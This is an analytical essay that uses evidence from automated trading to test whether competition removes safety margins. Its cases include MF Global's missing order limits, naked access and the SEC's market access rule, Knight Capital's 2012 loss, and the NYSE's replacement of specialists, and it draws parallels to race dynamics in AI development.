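# Evidence from automated markets on whether competition removes safety margins

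## What a safety margin is and how competition could remove it

In an automated market, programs make most of the individual bids, offers or price changes. Stock trading is the best-documented example. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment*, a 2010 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives an industry estimate that algorithms accounted for about 30% of the volume in US shares in 2005 and about 70% in 2009. Programs also set many prices in online shops and at petrol stations, and bid for the advertising space on a web page while the page loads.

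A safety margin is a buffer, check or protective feature that adds expense or delay in normal times but helps when something goes wrong. Economists and writers on AI risk have often argued that competition removes such margins, because a firm without one is cheaper or faster than its rivals every day and suffers the consequences only rarely. Automated markets offer a test of this argument, because programs have competed with each other there for about twenty years.

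### Buffers, oversight and features people value

A buffer is a reserve, such as capital, which is the money a firm can lose before it fails. Depth, the quantity on offer near the current price, is also a buffer because it absorbs large orders that would otherwise move the price a long way. A delay of a few seconds between an order and its execution is another, because it gives someone a chance to notice that the order is wrong.

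Oversight means that a person or a separate program checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. In 2002 a trader at the investment bank Bear Stearns entered an order to sell $4 billion of stock instead of $4 million, and more than $600 million was sold before anyone caught the error. Automatic limits on order size are meant to stop such mistakes. Human judgement also counts as oversight, as when a manager can overrule the price a program recommends.

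The features people value include privacy, restraint (a seller does not push prices as high as it could) and simplicity (a bidder can follow an auction's rules without hiring an expert). They protect users, but a firm can often make more money without them. They fit the definition of a safety margin less well than capital does, because users also benefit from them when nothing goes wrong, and they seldom protect the firm that pays for them.

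### How an exchange, a broker and a market maker work

An exchange is a marketplace where traders buy and sell shares, bonds and similar assets. Today, a computer called the matching engine pairs orders to buy with orders to sell. Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, a firm that takes a client's order and decides where to send it. *Market Centers*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the possible destinations: an exchange, a market maker, an electronic network that matches orders, or another division of the broker's own firm.

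A clearinghouse then settles the trade. Brokers that belong to the clearinghouse are financially responsible for their clients' trades, as the Chicago Fed explains, so they set limits on price and quantity and test each order against those limits before it reaches the exchange. This pre-trade risk check adds to latency, the delay between sending an order and the moment the exchange receives or confirms it. The price can move against fast traders during that delay, so some of them prefer a broker that does not check.

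A market maker continually offers both to buy and to sell. One that buys a share at $9.99 and sells it at $10.01 earns two cents, and the gap between the two prices is called the spread. In his speech *The race to zero*, Haldane (2011), then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, described the spread as the market maker's insurance premium. It covers the risk that the shares the market maker holds may lose value before it can sell them, and the risk that the trader on the other side may know more about the right price.

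Competition between market makers narrows the spread, which benefits investors on ordinary days. According to Haldane, volatility-adjusted spreads on UK shares fell from around 0.023 to 0.002 percentage points after 2004. A narrower spread can mean that market makers have lower costs, or that they carry less protection against a bad day and will withdraw when one comes. Figures from calm periods cannot separate these two explanations. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) reported that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that studies had found some types of it may worsen periods of stress.

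### A game with two brokers

A small game with illustrative numbers shows how competition could remove a pre-trade check that two brokers would both rather keep. The brokers serve the same clients, and each decides whether to check orders.

If both brokers check their orders, each earns 10. If only one skips the check, it is faster and takes business worth 4 from its rival. Its unchecked orders also cause occasional accidents, with an expected loss of 2 to itself and 1 to the rival. The broker that skips ends with 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, and the rival with 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. If both skip, neither is faster, so no business moves. Each loses an expected 2 from its own accidents and 1 from the other's, and ends with 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. In the table, the first number in each cell is Broker A's payoff and the second is Broker B's.

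| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A skips** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B checks, A earns 12 by skipping and 10 by checking. If B skips, A earns 7 by skipping and 5 by checking. A earns 2 more by skipping whatever B does, so trusting B to check doesn't change A's choice. B reasons the same way, so both skip and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had checked.

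A common rule, a requirement that binds all competitors, restores the 10. Neither broker loses business by obeying it, because the other has to obey it too. The rule has to be enforced, but the penalty doesn't have to be severe, because any expected penalty above 2 removes the gain from cheating.

Skipping pays for a broker whenever the business it takes, *t*, is greater than its own expected loss, *s*. If *e* is the loss that falls on the rival, skipping leaves the two brokers worse off in total whenever *s* + *e* is greater than zero. The loss *e* is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the one who chose, so it plays no part in the decision to skip.

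The problem remains even if the law makes each broker pay for all the damage it causes. Suppose the skipper bears the whole loss of 3 and the rival none. Skipping alone then earns 11, against 10 for checking, and skipping when the rival also skips earns 7, against 6 for checking. The argument fails only if the skipper's own loss exceeds the 4 it takes, or if the business it can take is worth less than its own loss of 2. If its own loss is 5, for example, skipping alone earns 9 and checking earns 10. If it can win business worth only 1, skipping alone again earns 9. In both examples, checking also earns more when the rival skips.

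Two other changes to the game would alter what its result means. First, the game leaves out the running cost of the check. If dropping the check saved each broker 4, both would earn 11 without it, so dropping it would be in their own interest. Second, the whole loss of 3 per broker could fall on outside investors. Two brokers that skip the check would then still earn 10 each and have no reason to ask for a rule, although the public would lose 6.

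The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the version with many players. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a professional player who told *Newsweek* that he wore no helmet "because the other guys don't", and that everyone would wear one if the league required it. In Schelling's definition, all players face the same choice between restraint and no restraint. Each does better without restraint whatever the others do, but each also benefits when more of the others choose restraint. The number *k* is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves together while everyone else carries on. If *k* equals the whole population, only a rule that covers everyone will work. If *k* is smaller, a group of careful firms can survive, though the firms outside it do better still.

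The same reasoning applies across borders. The Chicago Fed warned that limiting fast trading in one jurisdiction might only drive firms to another with weaker controls.

Real brokers also compete with each other more than once. Suppose each broker keeps checking until the other skips, then stops checking for good. Skipping then earns a broker 2 more today but 3 less in every later period, so a broker does better by checking if it values each period's earnings at 40% or more of those of the period before. This only works if the brokers can see each other's choices. Schelling noted that anyone can count the cars with snow tyres, but it is harder to know how many carry a tow chain. Like tow chains, a broker's internal checks are hard for others to see.

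### The case that competition rewards safety

But a long-standing and respected view in economics is that firms that sell unsafe products lose customers. Buyers who can judge a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, an accident damages the seller's reputation, and courts and regulators impose further costs. In the two-broker game, these forces reduce the payoff of 4 or raise the payoff of 2. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out this view, then argues that competition can still push AI companies towards too little safety.

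Clients can reward a careful broker only if they can tell it from a careless one. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which have strong reasons to reach the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces together make the companies bear more of the cost of failure. That answer only partly supports competition, because regulation is a rule imposed on every company rather than a result of competition between them.

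Share trading has its own versions of insurance and the fear of ruin. Clearinghouses demand collateral from their members and make them pay into a pool that covers the losses if one of them fails. The pool gives members a reason to care about each other's controls, although it also spreads the cost of one member's carelessness over the rest. The fear of ruin gives owners a motive to pay for checks. The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise what had happened.

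But a firm cannot lose more than it has, so a thinly capitalised broker may find the gamble attractive when a well-capitalised one would not. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* describes investors as the main winners from electronic trading, but it also warns of systemic risk from poorly capitalised brokers in electronic markets.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model in which competition generally strengthens the incentive to invest in safety. Several firms build products on one supplier's language model. Accidents raise a firm's cost per unit sold, so a firm that invests in safety has lower costs, sells more and takes sales from its rivals. Each firm therefore generally invests more than the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. With two firms whose products are halfway to being perfect substitutes, Tsoy's formulas imply that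 the incentive to cut accident costs is a third stronger for a competing firm than for an industry that acts as one. Competing firms invest more than the level that would maximise market welfare (the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from the products) only where competition is intense. At the same degree of substitution, this requires at least eight firms.

Much of the disagreement between the two-broker game and Tsoy's model arises because the careless firm wins customers in the first and the careful firm wins them in the second. Theory alone will not settle which is right. Tsoy's model is also limited because it assumes that accidents cost the firms money, leaves out catastrophic risks, and does not directly count the harm accidents do to consumers in its measure of welfare. Even in this model, having more rivals lowers each firm's profits and therefore its own spending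 on safety, and the supplier of the language model may invest too little.

### Why writers on AI risk cite these markets

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as buying or negotiating, for a person or firm. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect agents that act on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. They cite trading as a precedent, arguing that competition there requires programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them, which gives people less chance to react when things go wrong. They use the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as a case study and recommend drawing lessons from financial regulation.

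The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that an AI developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Share trading provides more direct evidence for the claim about agents at work than for the one about their developers.

### Four questions for every case

Anyone who says that competition removed a safety margin from a particular market has four questions to answer.

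1. Was there a margin? Somebody must be able to name the buffer, check or feature and say what harm it prevented.
2. Did it shrink? Evidence from periods of stress counts for more than averages over calm ones.
3. Was competition the cause? Error, cost-cutting that a monopolist would also have done, regulation, or the decision of one powerful actor can each remove a margin.
4. What restored it, if anything did? The two-broker game predicts that a lone firm will not bring the margin back unless the payoffs change. A firm that does so unprompted, and prospers, is evidence against the game.

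The hardest question is usually whether competition caused the margin to shrink. Haldane (2012), in *Financial arms races*, argued that banks reduced their capital relative to their lending before the financial crisis to keep up with rivals' returns. The average return on equity at UK banks rose from 1% in 1989 to 38% in 2007, and heavier borrowing explains almost all of the pre-crisis rise in bank returns. The motive is less certain, because executives whose pay depended on those returns had a reason to borrow more even without rivals. Regulation can also be hard to separate from competition. Haldane traced part of the growth of high-frequency trading, which depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second, to US and European rules from the mid-2000s that were meant to increase competition between exchanges.

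A margin can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Hammond and colleagues describe how developers and users keep the agents that perform well and discard the others. If the agents that perform well in normal times are the ones without a margin, those with a margin are discarded. Good evidence that competition removed a margin would be customers who moved to the firm without one, managers who named their rivals as the reason for dropping it, or a margin that survived where there were few rivals.

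## Pre-trade risk checks dropped for speed

### MF Global's missing order limits

MF Global was a broker in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. In February 2008 it lost $141 million within hours because no order limit blocked an employee's orders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, later described the events in a settlement order.

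According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of MF Global Inc*, the employee, a broker in the Memphis office, began selling wheat futures from home on the evening of 26 February. He was trading for his own account, which was $3,004 overdrawn. By 6 a.m. he was short 16,174 contracts for May delivery, so he would lose money if the price rose. Later that morning it rose as far as the exchange's rules allowed. He lost $141,020,850, which he could not pay. MF Global, a member of the clearinghouse, was responsible for his trades, so it paid the same day.

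In *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says*, the trade publication Risk.net reported that the firm's chief executive, Kevin Davis, admitted the limits were missing because the company had deliberately disabled the controls on its internal terminals. The company did so because the controls slowed brokers down when they were taking several telephone orders at once.

The CFTC instead said that MF Global's order system could cap the number of contracts an employee held, but that the cap was "misconfigured" and the firm had not tested it adequately. The firm let the employee go on trading partly because it believed that suitable limits were in place. That belief is hard to reconcile with deliberately disabling the limits, unless one part of the firm did not know what another had done.

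Other safeguards failed too. A month earlier, the same employee had made 1,594 trades overnight with about $400 in his account, for a profit of $37,000. His supervisor had lent him the money to trade with and was being repaid out of the commissions. The supervisor told him by e-mail that the volume was "out of line" but did not report it to the compliance department. On the night of the loss, no one monitoring risk noticed the position. One person in New York was watching risk for all the firm's US operations until 11 p.m., when the risk departments in Singapore and London took over.

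MF Global is therefore mixed evidence that competition removes safety margins. If Davis was right, the firm gave one up for speed. But he spoke of processing times and not of rivals, so the link to competition is an inference. It assumes that a broker that enters telephone orders slowly may lose customers to a faster one.

MF Global brought the limits back without needing a common rule, adding them to all its internal terminals within days. It then hired consultants to test them and put more risk staff on duty outside normal hours, as Risk.net reported in *MF Global reveals new safeguards*. Almost two years later, the CFTC (2009) imposed a $10 million penalty for this lapse and three other failures of supervision. The firm had borne the whole loss, which gave it a strong reason to pay for checks, but it acted only after the accident.

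### How naked access worked

MF Global's missing limits exposed it to losses from its own staff's trades. Other brokers took a similar risk with their clients' trades, through an arrangement called naked access.

1. A broker that belonged to an exchange let a client use its market participant identifier, the code that tells the exchange which firm is trading.
2. The client's program sent orders straight to the exchange under that code. The orders did not pass through the broker's computers, and no filter checked them on the way.
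3. The exchange matched the orders, and the trades took place.
4. The exchange sent the broker a record of the trade. Some exchanges did this within microseconds, others only at the end of the day.
5. The broker was legally responsible for everything done under its code. If the client could not pay, the loss fell on the broker that cleared the trade.

Clients could also trade electronically without giving up the checks. With direct market access, as the SEC uses the term, the client enters its own orders, but they pass through the broker's systems. With sponsored access, orders bypass those systems, though a filter may still check them. Sponsored access without a filter was called naked access.

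Clients bypassed the broker mainly for speed. The SEC (2010), in the release adopting its rule against naked access, noted that sponsored and direct access could also keep a client's trading strategy confidential and reduce commissions and exchange fees. The same release cites an outside estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of the daily volume in US shares. The SEC believed that most brokers already ran pre-trade checks, so a minority of brokers probably handled much of this volume for a small number of very active clients.

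In an example from the SEC, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second for two minutes before anyone notices. If the average order is for 300 shares at $20, those 120,000 orders are worth $720 million. The firm's loss would depend on how far prices move before it can undo the trades. Even so, a broker with $500,000 of capital, the SEC's upper limit for a small broker, would be responsible for orders worth more than its entire capital within a tenth of a second.

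Serious errors had already occurred. On 30 September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm drove Google's share price down by 93% at one point, and many trades had to be cancelled. The SEC did not say that those orders came through naked access.

Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC warned that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. Its reasoning matches the two-broker game, but the warning was a forecast made in support of the SEC's own rule, and the brokers that had refused were still in business in 2010.

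*How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2011), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites technology suppliers who said that some clearing brokers might be setting no limits for clients with direct access "in the race to get more business". Some of these suppliers sell risk controls, so they had an interest in saying that brokers lacked them. Trading firms' objections to the SEC's proposal are perhaps stronger evidence. According to one letter, the delay from sending orders through a broker's checks would make some small firms' trading programs useless. Clients with that concern had good reason to prefer a broker that did not check their orders.

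Naked access therefore supports the claim that competition removes safety margins. Pre-trade risk checks existed, but a large part of the market traded without them, and brokers that dropped them could offer faster access than brokers that kept them. The evidence does not include a record of clients switching to brokers that had dropped the checks from those that had kept them.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

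The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It covers every broker with access to a US exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that also matches orders), whether the broker is trading with its own money or acting for clients.

The rule requires two kinds of automatic financial check before an order reaches the market. The first rejects any order that would take a client over its credit limit, or the broker over a limit on its own capital. The broker must count orders toward these limits when they are entered rather than when they trade, because exposure can build up within seconds. It may discount orders that are unlikely to trade if it has a reasonable model for doing so.

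The second check rejects orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The SEC's example is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. The check has to assess orders one at a time or over a short period, since a faulty program can send thousands of orders that each look normal.

Brokers must also stop orders that would break trading rules, such as orders in a share whose trading has been halted. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and the broker's surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of each trade.

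A credit limit is harder to apply when a client trades on several exchanges. If a client with a $1 million limit trades on five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it then cannot shift unused credit from one exchange to another. To do that, it needs a system that tracks all the client's orders together.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers accepted a client's assurance that it had suitable controls. Now a broker may buy its software from an independent supplier or use tools that an exchange provides, but it may not rely on software that the client built or runs. The SEC objected that such clients would be policing themselves. The one exception is that a broker can assign certain regulatory checks by written contract to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, though the original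 broker remains responsible for the result.

Each year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several firms objected that the certification duplicated an existing certificate. Another argued that a chief executive would not understand computerised controls and would have to hire a consultant for $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC kept the requirement because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible. It estimated that certification would take five hours of the chief executive's time.

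Estimates of the total cost also differed widely. The SEC's figures work out at about $83,000 per broker to set up the controls and $82,000 a year to maintain them. Firms that wrote to the SEC estimated that the technology alone would cost from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and most brokers already had most of what they needed.

The SEC largely accepted the objections about speed. It agreed that the checks would probably add latency, reduce the number of shares on offer and raise trading costs, and that some small brokers might suffer or merge. It judged that ending unfiltered access justified these drawbacks.

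Nearly all the firms and individuals who sent comments to the SEC supported the rule's aim, as the two-broker game predicts. But support from large firms is weaker evidence for the game than it seems. Small brokers had used sponsored access to match the speed of larger brokers that had their own direct connections, so a large firm could favour the rule simply because it would stop small brokers from keeping up.

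### Knight Capital, a year after the rule

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the rule took effect, it lost more than $460 million in an accident that began with a fault in its software. The best account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded, so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

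In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) for orders from small investors. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

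When the new programme opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter to stop it. In 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in 74 others.

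Its loss was about 7% of the value of these positions. At that rate, the $720 million of orders in the SEC's earlier example would have led to a loss of about $50 million.

Knight did have some controls, but they were in the wrong places:

- It checked orders before they reached the faulty program but did not compare what came out with what had gone in.
- A cap on prices did not apply to these orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.
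- The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account went over it. At the average rate that morning, it would have reached the limit in about a second.
- The main risk monitor relied on someone watching it. It did not display the limits, and it ran late when trading was heavy.

Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, the system also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

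Rule 15c3-5 required Knight to have automatic limits of this kind, and the SEC found that Knight had violated the rule from the day compliance was first required. The chief executive's certification for 2012 was also defective because it did not state that the controls complied with the rule. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). This was the SEC's first case under the rule, according to *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, a note by the law firm Seward & Kissel.

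The SEC fined Knight less than 3% of what the accident had cost. Customers reacted much faster. Clark (2012), in *How to keep markets safe in the era of high-speed trading*, reported that three online brokers, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, stopped sending Knight their orders for a time. Knight came close to bankruptcy, and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following year. Knight's carelessness had severe consequences in the market, but the threat of such consequences had not been enough to make it link its limits to its trading.

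The Knight accident is weak evidence that competition removes safety margins. It is better evidence that a common rule does little until somebody checks that firms obey it. The SEC approved the NYSE programme on 3 July, so firms had only four weeks to prepare for the opening, and a firm that was not ready risked losing orders to rivals that were. That may have encouraged haste. But the SEC's findings describe neglect. Knight had left the old code in place for nine years and had failed to test it for seven, and a second look at eight servers would have taken very little time.

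In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London made an input error that left a basket order, a single instruction to trade many different shares, far larger than intended. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but the rest went to a program that began selling shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled it. The UK's financial regulators later fined the bank. They found that it had no hard block to reject the whole basket, and that the trader could dismiss the on-screen warnings without reading them all. Rule 15c3-5, which did not govern these sales, calls for controls that reject such orders, and this case suggests why a warning is a poor substitute.

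### Where firms still trimmed their checks

Rule 15c3-5 made naked access illegal in the United States. It required risk controls to be "reasonably designed" but did not specify how strict the limits had to be. The SEC deliberately avoided a single standard for all brokers, so firms could still compete by checking less or by checking faster.

The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, whose staff interviewed more than 30 technology suppliers, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearinghouses. The bank published the results between November 2011 and October 2012, so they describe the market at about the time the rule took effect. The sample was small and mostly American, and the firms described their own controls.

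*How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) draws on interviews, nine of them with proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. All nine firms ran pre-trade checks, but none applied every check to every strategy, and most ran fewer checks on some strategies to reduce latency. Every firm still limited order size and the position it could build up in a day, and all but one stopped trading when losses reached a set level. Only about half checked that an order's price was within a sensible range.

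These firms left out checks where speed mattered most, even though they would bear most of the loss from their own mistakes. Leaving them out fits the two-broker game, but it may also have been reasonable, because an extra check might add little if a strategy trades in small amounts and a position limit already covers it.

Brokers faced a similar choice with their clients. For *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, Clark and Ranjan (2012) interviewed five brokers. Some brokers set fewer limits for clients they considered less risky, so those clients' orders could reach the market sooner. Brokers could also compete by building or buying systems that ran the checks as quickly as possible. This kind of competition shortens the delay the checks cause and gives firms less reason to drop them.

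One of the five refused to let clients connect directly to markets. It rejected any order that would leave a client without enough collateral and limited the number of orders a client could send each second. It had asked to be interviewed to express its concerns about direct access. A broker this careful could evidently stay in business, although the study does not report how much trade it lost.

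Runaway programs were more common than the researchers had expected. Every exchange had experienced one, as had two of the four brokers that allowed direct access and six of the nine trading firms, although the figure for trading firms includes those affected by someone else's program. One exchange said such incidents were extremely rare, while another saw runaway programs or obvious errors every day in thinly traded options.

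The researchers found that the causes varied. In 2009 an exchange stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and one client's program sent it 999,000 orders. In late 2010 another client altered some old code, put it straight into use and lost a substantial sum in two minutes. When one trading firm fixed the error that caused its first runaway program, it introduced the bug that caused its second. Some checks worked. When a program at another firm failed to record that its orders had been confirmed and kept selling, the firm's risk system shut it down within seconds.

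### Layers that relied on each other

An order can pass through checks at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange, but Clark found that some firms relied on checks at another level to catch mistakes. Some brokers ran no checks and depended entirely on the exchange. Staff at one exchange told Clark and Ranjan that some trading firms did the same.

The exchanges could not always provide that protection. One let market makers set their own limits, and staff said most set them too high to give any protection. Only one of the five exchanges limited the total value a firm could trade. Exchange staff pointed out that a firm that had sold $1 trillion of shares with them might have bought the same amount elsewhere, and they had no way of knowing. An options exchange said that credit risk was the clearinghouse's concern.

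This kind of gap can appear without much competition, because each firm saves money and time if another does the checking, and each may believe that another is doing it. Competition for speed makes it more tempting to leave the checks to others. The SEC responded by making brokers responsible for the checks whatever the exchange does, and brokers that relied on exchange tools still had to make sure the tools worked.

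All nine trading firms also had a kill switch as a last resort. Depending on the firm, it could stop one trader, one strategy or the whole business. Three of the five exchanges offered one too, though not always to every customer. A kill switch adds no delay to ordinary orders, so competition for speed gives firms no reason to remove it. But most were manual, so somebody had to notice the problem and decide to act. At MF Global, 38 minutes passed between when a member of the risk staff knew of the wheat position and when the firm had cut off the trader's access, and by then he had closed most of the position himself.

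Clark listed four controls that might have limited Knight's loss: a kill switch, a cap on the number of orders sent in a given time, a limit on positions during the day and a limit on losses. The last three can work without anyone watching.

A firm's internal rewards can weaken or strengthen its risk limits. One of the nine trading firms said it gave higher risk limits to the traders who made the most money. Another held the head of each trading desk personally liable for breaches. It had once charged a desk head the full amount of a loss, and it gave desk heads no share of any profit made by breaking a limit.

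### Why a check at the exchange delays everyone equally

A trader who wants to arrive first is not disadvantaged by a delay that applies equally to everyone. Suppose firm A's orders take 50 microseconds to reach the matching engine and firm B's take 55. If A's broker adds a check that takes 10 microseconds and B's broker does not, A arrives at 60 and loses to B. If the exchange instead runs the same check on both orders on its own server, A arrives at 60 and B at 65. A is still first, so neither firm gains by asking for less protection.

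When asked what they would change about the markets, some trading firms suggested requiring every exchange to apply the same pre-trade checks to all participants, so that everyone would face the same delay. Clark found that firms at every level were looking to regulators to establish good practice and monitor it. But some trading firms said that they understood the risks better than regulators and did not need guidance.

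Several firms had made a similar suggestion to the SEC in 2010, arguing that exchanges were the best place for some of the checks. The SEC encouraged exchanges to offer them but left the main duty with brokers. An exchange can reject an order that is too large or badly priced, but it cannot see what the client has done elsewhere. A broker can often add up a client's exposure more easily, unless the client uses several brokers.

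Even when checks delay every firm on an exchange equally, they can put that exchange at a disadvantage, because the number of checks and the time they take vary between exchanges. Some staff worried that firms would move to foreign exchanges with looser controls, particularly in Asia. Staff at a non-US exchange said competition between European clearinghouses was already creating "a race to the bottom in risk management".

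## Traders with a duty to keep trading

Risk checks stop orders that should never reach an exchange, but they don't help an investor who has to sell when nobody wants to buy. Until 2008, every share listed on the New York Stock Exchange had a specialist, a trader whom the exchange required to buy when there were few other buyers and to sell when there were few other sellers. Designated market makers, who replaced the specialists, have kept part of that duty.

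### The specialist's bargain

A specialist worked for an independent trading firm and managed the market in the shares the NYSE had assigned to it. Brokers brought their orders to the specialist's post on the trading floor, and the specialist published the best prices available. The NYSE described this arrangement in its proposal to end it, which the SEC (2008) published for comment.

Specialists were obliged to trade with their own capital, as far as practicable, to keep the market fair and orderly. If a stock last traded at $20 and the next customer was bidding $19.50, the specialist was supposed to bid in between, so that the price fell in small steps. The exchange set a guideline for each stock, updated daily, on how far its price should move as a given number of shares traded. Staff reviewed whether specialists followed the guidelines and could refer those who didn't for discipline.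 Patrick Healy, a former trading executive at Bear Stearns, told Bloomberg in 2010 that a specialist who failed in the duty "got canned, and someone else traded the stock".

Specialists also had a negative obligation not to trade for themselves unless the trade was reasonably necessary to keep the market orderly, and at any given price they had to let outside customers trade first. In one of the NYSE's examples, there are bids for 1,000 shares at $20.05: 300 from a customer, 400 from two floor brokers acting for clients, and 300 from the specialist. If someone sells 400 shares, the specialist gets none, and if someone sells 800, the specialist gets 100.

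In return, specialists saw supply and demand before anyone else and earned the spread on much of the trading in their shares. Even after computers took over most of the matching in 2006, a specialist's program received information about each incoming order before other traders did. The profits from these advantages on ordinary days could cover losses on bad days.

### How the bargain stopped paying

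In 2001, US exchanges cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares at a spread of one step earned $62.50 before the change and $10 after it, and investors kept the difference. Bloomberg reported that the number of specialist firms on the NYSE fell from 25 in 2000 to 5 in 2010.

Orders were also moving to electronic rivals. In a speech as SEC chairman, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010) said that the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks had fallen from nearly 80% to about 26% over the previous five years. The rest was spread over more than 10 exchanges, more than 30 dark pools (private venues that do not display their orders) and more than 200 brokers that filled clients' orders themselves.

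Specialists with a smaller share of the trading earned the spread on fewer trades, and their early look at orders was worth less when most orders went elsewhere. Their duty to keep trading did not shrink with their share, because a fall in price on any other venue soon reached the NYSE. Traders on most of those venues could stop quoting whenever it was unprofitable.

Regulation contributed to the change. The SEC had promoted penny pricing and competition between exchanges, and the NYSE partly blamed Regulation NMS, a set of SEC rules, for dispersing trading in NYSE-listed shares across different markets. The NYSE had also automated its own market to offer customers the speed of electronic trading. It told the SEC that by 2008 trades and quotes changed so fast that people at the trading post could hardly follow them.

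### What the NYSE changed in 2008

In June 2008 the NYSE proposed to replace specialists with designated market makers. It argued mainly that the old rules had been written for a manual market in which the specialist knew more than anyone else. Because everyone now received prices and orders electronically, it called the negative obligation "an outmoded vestige". It also argued that the rules could "unduly hamstring" specialists who had to compete with faster traders.

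The SEC approved the change on 24 October 2008. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2008), records which duties and privileges would remain.

| Duty or privilege | Specialist | Designated market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with own capital to keep the market orderly | Yes | Kept |
| Hold minimum capital and follow the guidelines on price moves | Yes | Kept |
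| Return with orders on the other side after certain aggressive trades | Yes | Kept |
| Set prices at the open, the close and some other difficult moments | Yes | Kept |
| Trade for oneself only when the market needs it | Yes | Dropped |
| Let outside customers trade first at the same price | Yes | Dropped |
| Take responsibility for publishing all the best quotes | Yes | Dropped |
| Match the best price in the country for a minimum share of the day | No | Added |
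| See each incoming order early | Yes | Dropped |
| Give the exchange a hidden schedule of extra shares to trade at set prices | No | Added |

The new quoting minimum was low. A designated market maker had to match the best national price for 10% of the six-and-a-half-hour trading day in stocks that averaged fewer than a million shares traded a day, and for 5%, or less than 20 minutes, in busier stocks.

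The exchange also averaged the figure over a month, and a firm that missed the minimum could not compete for new listings. A firm that quoted at the best price for 6% of the time on 20 days and stayed away on the 21st would still average 5.7%. The quoting rule therefore gave investors little protection on a single bad day, when they had to rely on the vaguer duty to keep the market orderly.

The SEC had doubts, mostly about fairness to customers. Under the new rules for sharing out a trade, the designated market maker counted as one participant, each floor broker counted as one, and all outside customers together counted as one. Suppose a designated market maker, one floor broker and ten outside customers each bid for 300 shares at the same price, and someone sells 900. Leaving aside a bonus for whoever set the price, the designated market maker and the broker get 300 shares each, and the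 ten customers share the other 300.

The SEC was concerned that this could discourage customers from posting orders, although it had received no comment letters on the proposal. It approved the main trading rules only as a pilot until October 2009 and asked the NYSE for monthly statistics on spreads, depth and the time designated market makers spent at the best price. These averages would have revealed a decline in ordinary trading but were less suited to detecting a loss of protection in a crash.

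### The case against the specialists

The early look at orders had given specialists an opportunity to cheat. In March 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle SEC and NYSE charges that they had traded for themselves at the expense of customers' orders. The negative obligation had been in force throughout. Ending the early look removed that opportunity, which arguably protected customers better than the obligation had.

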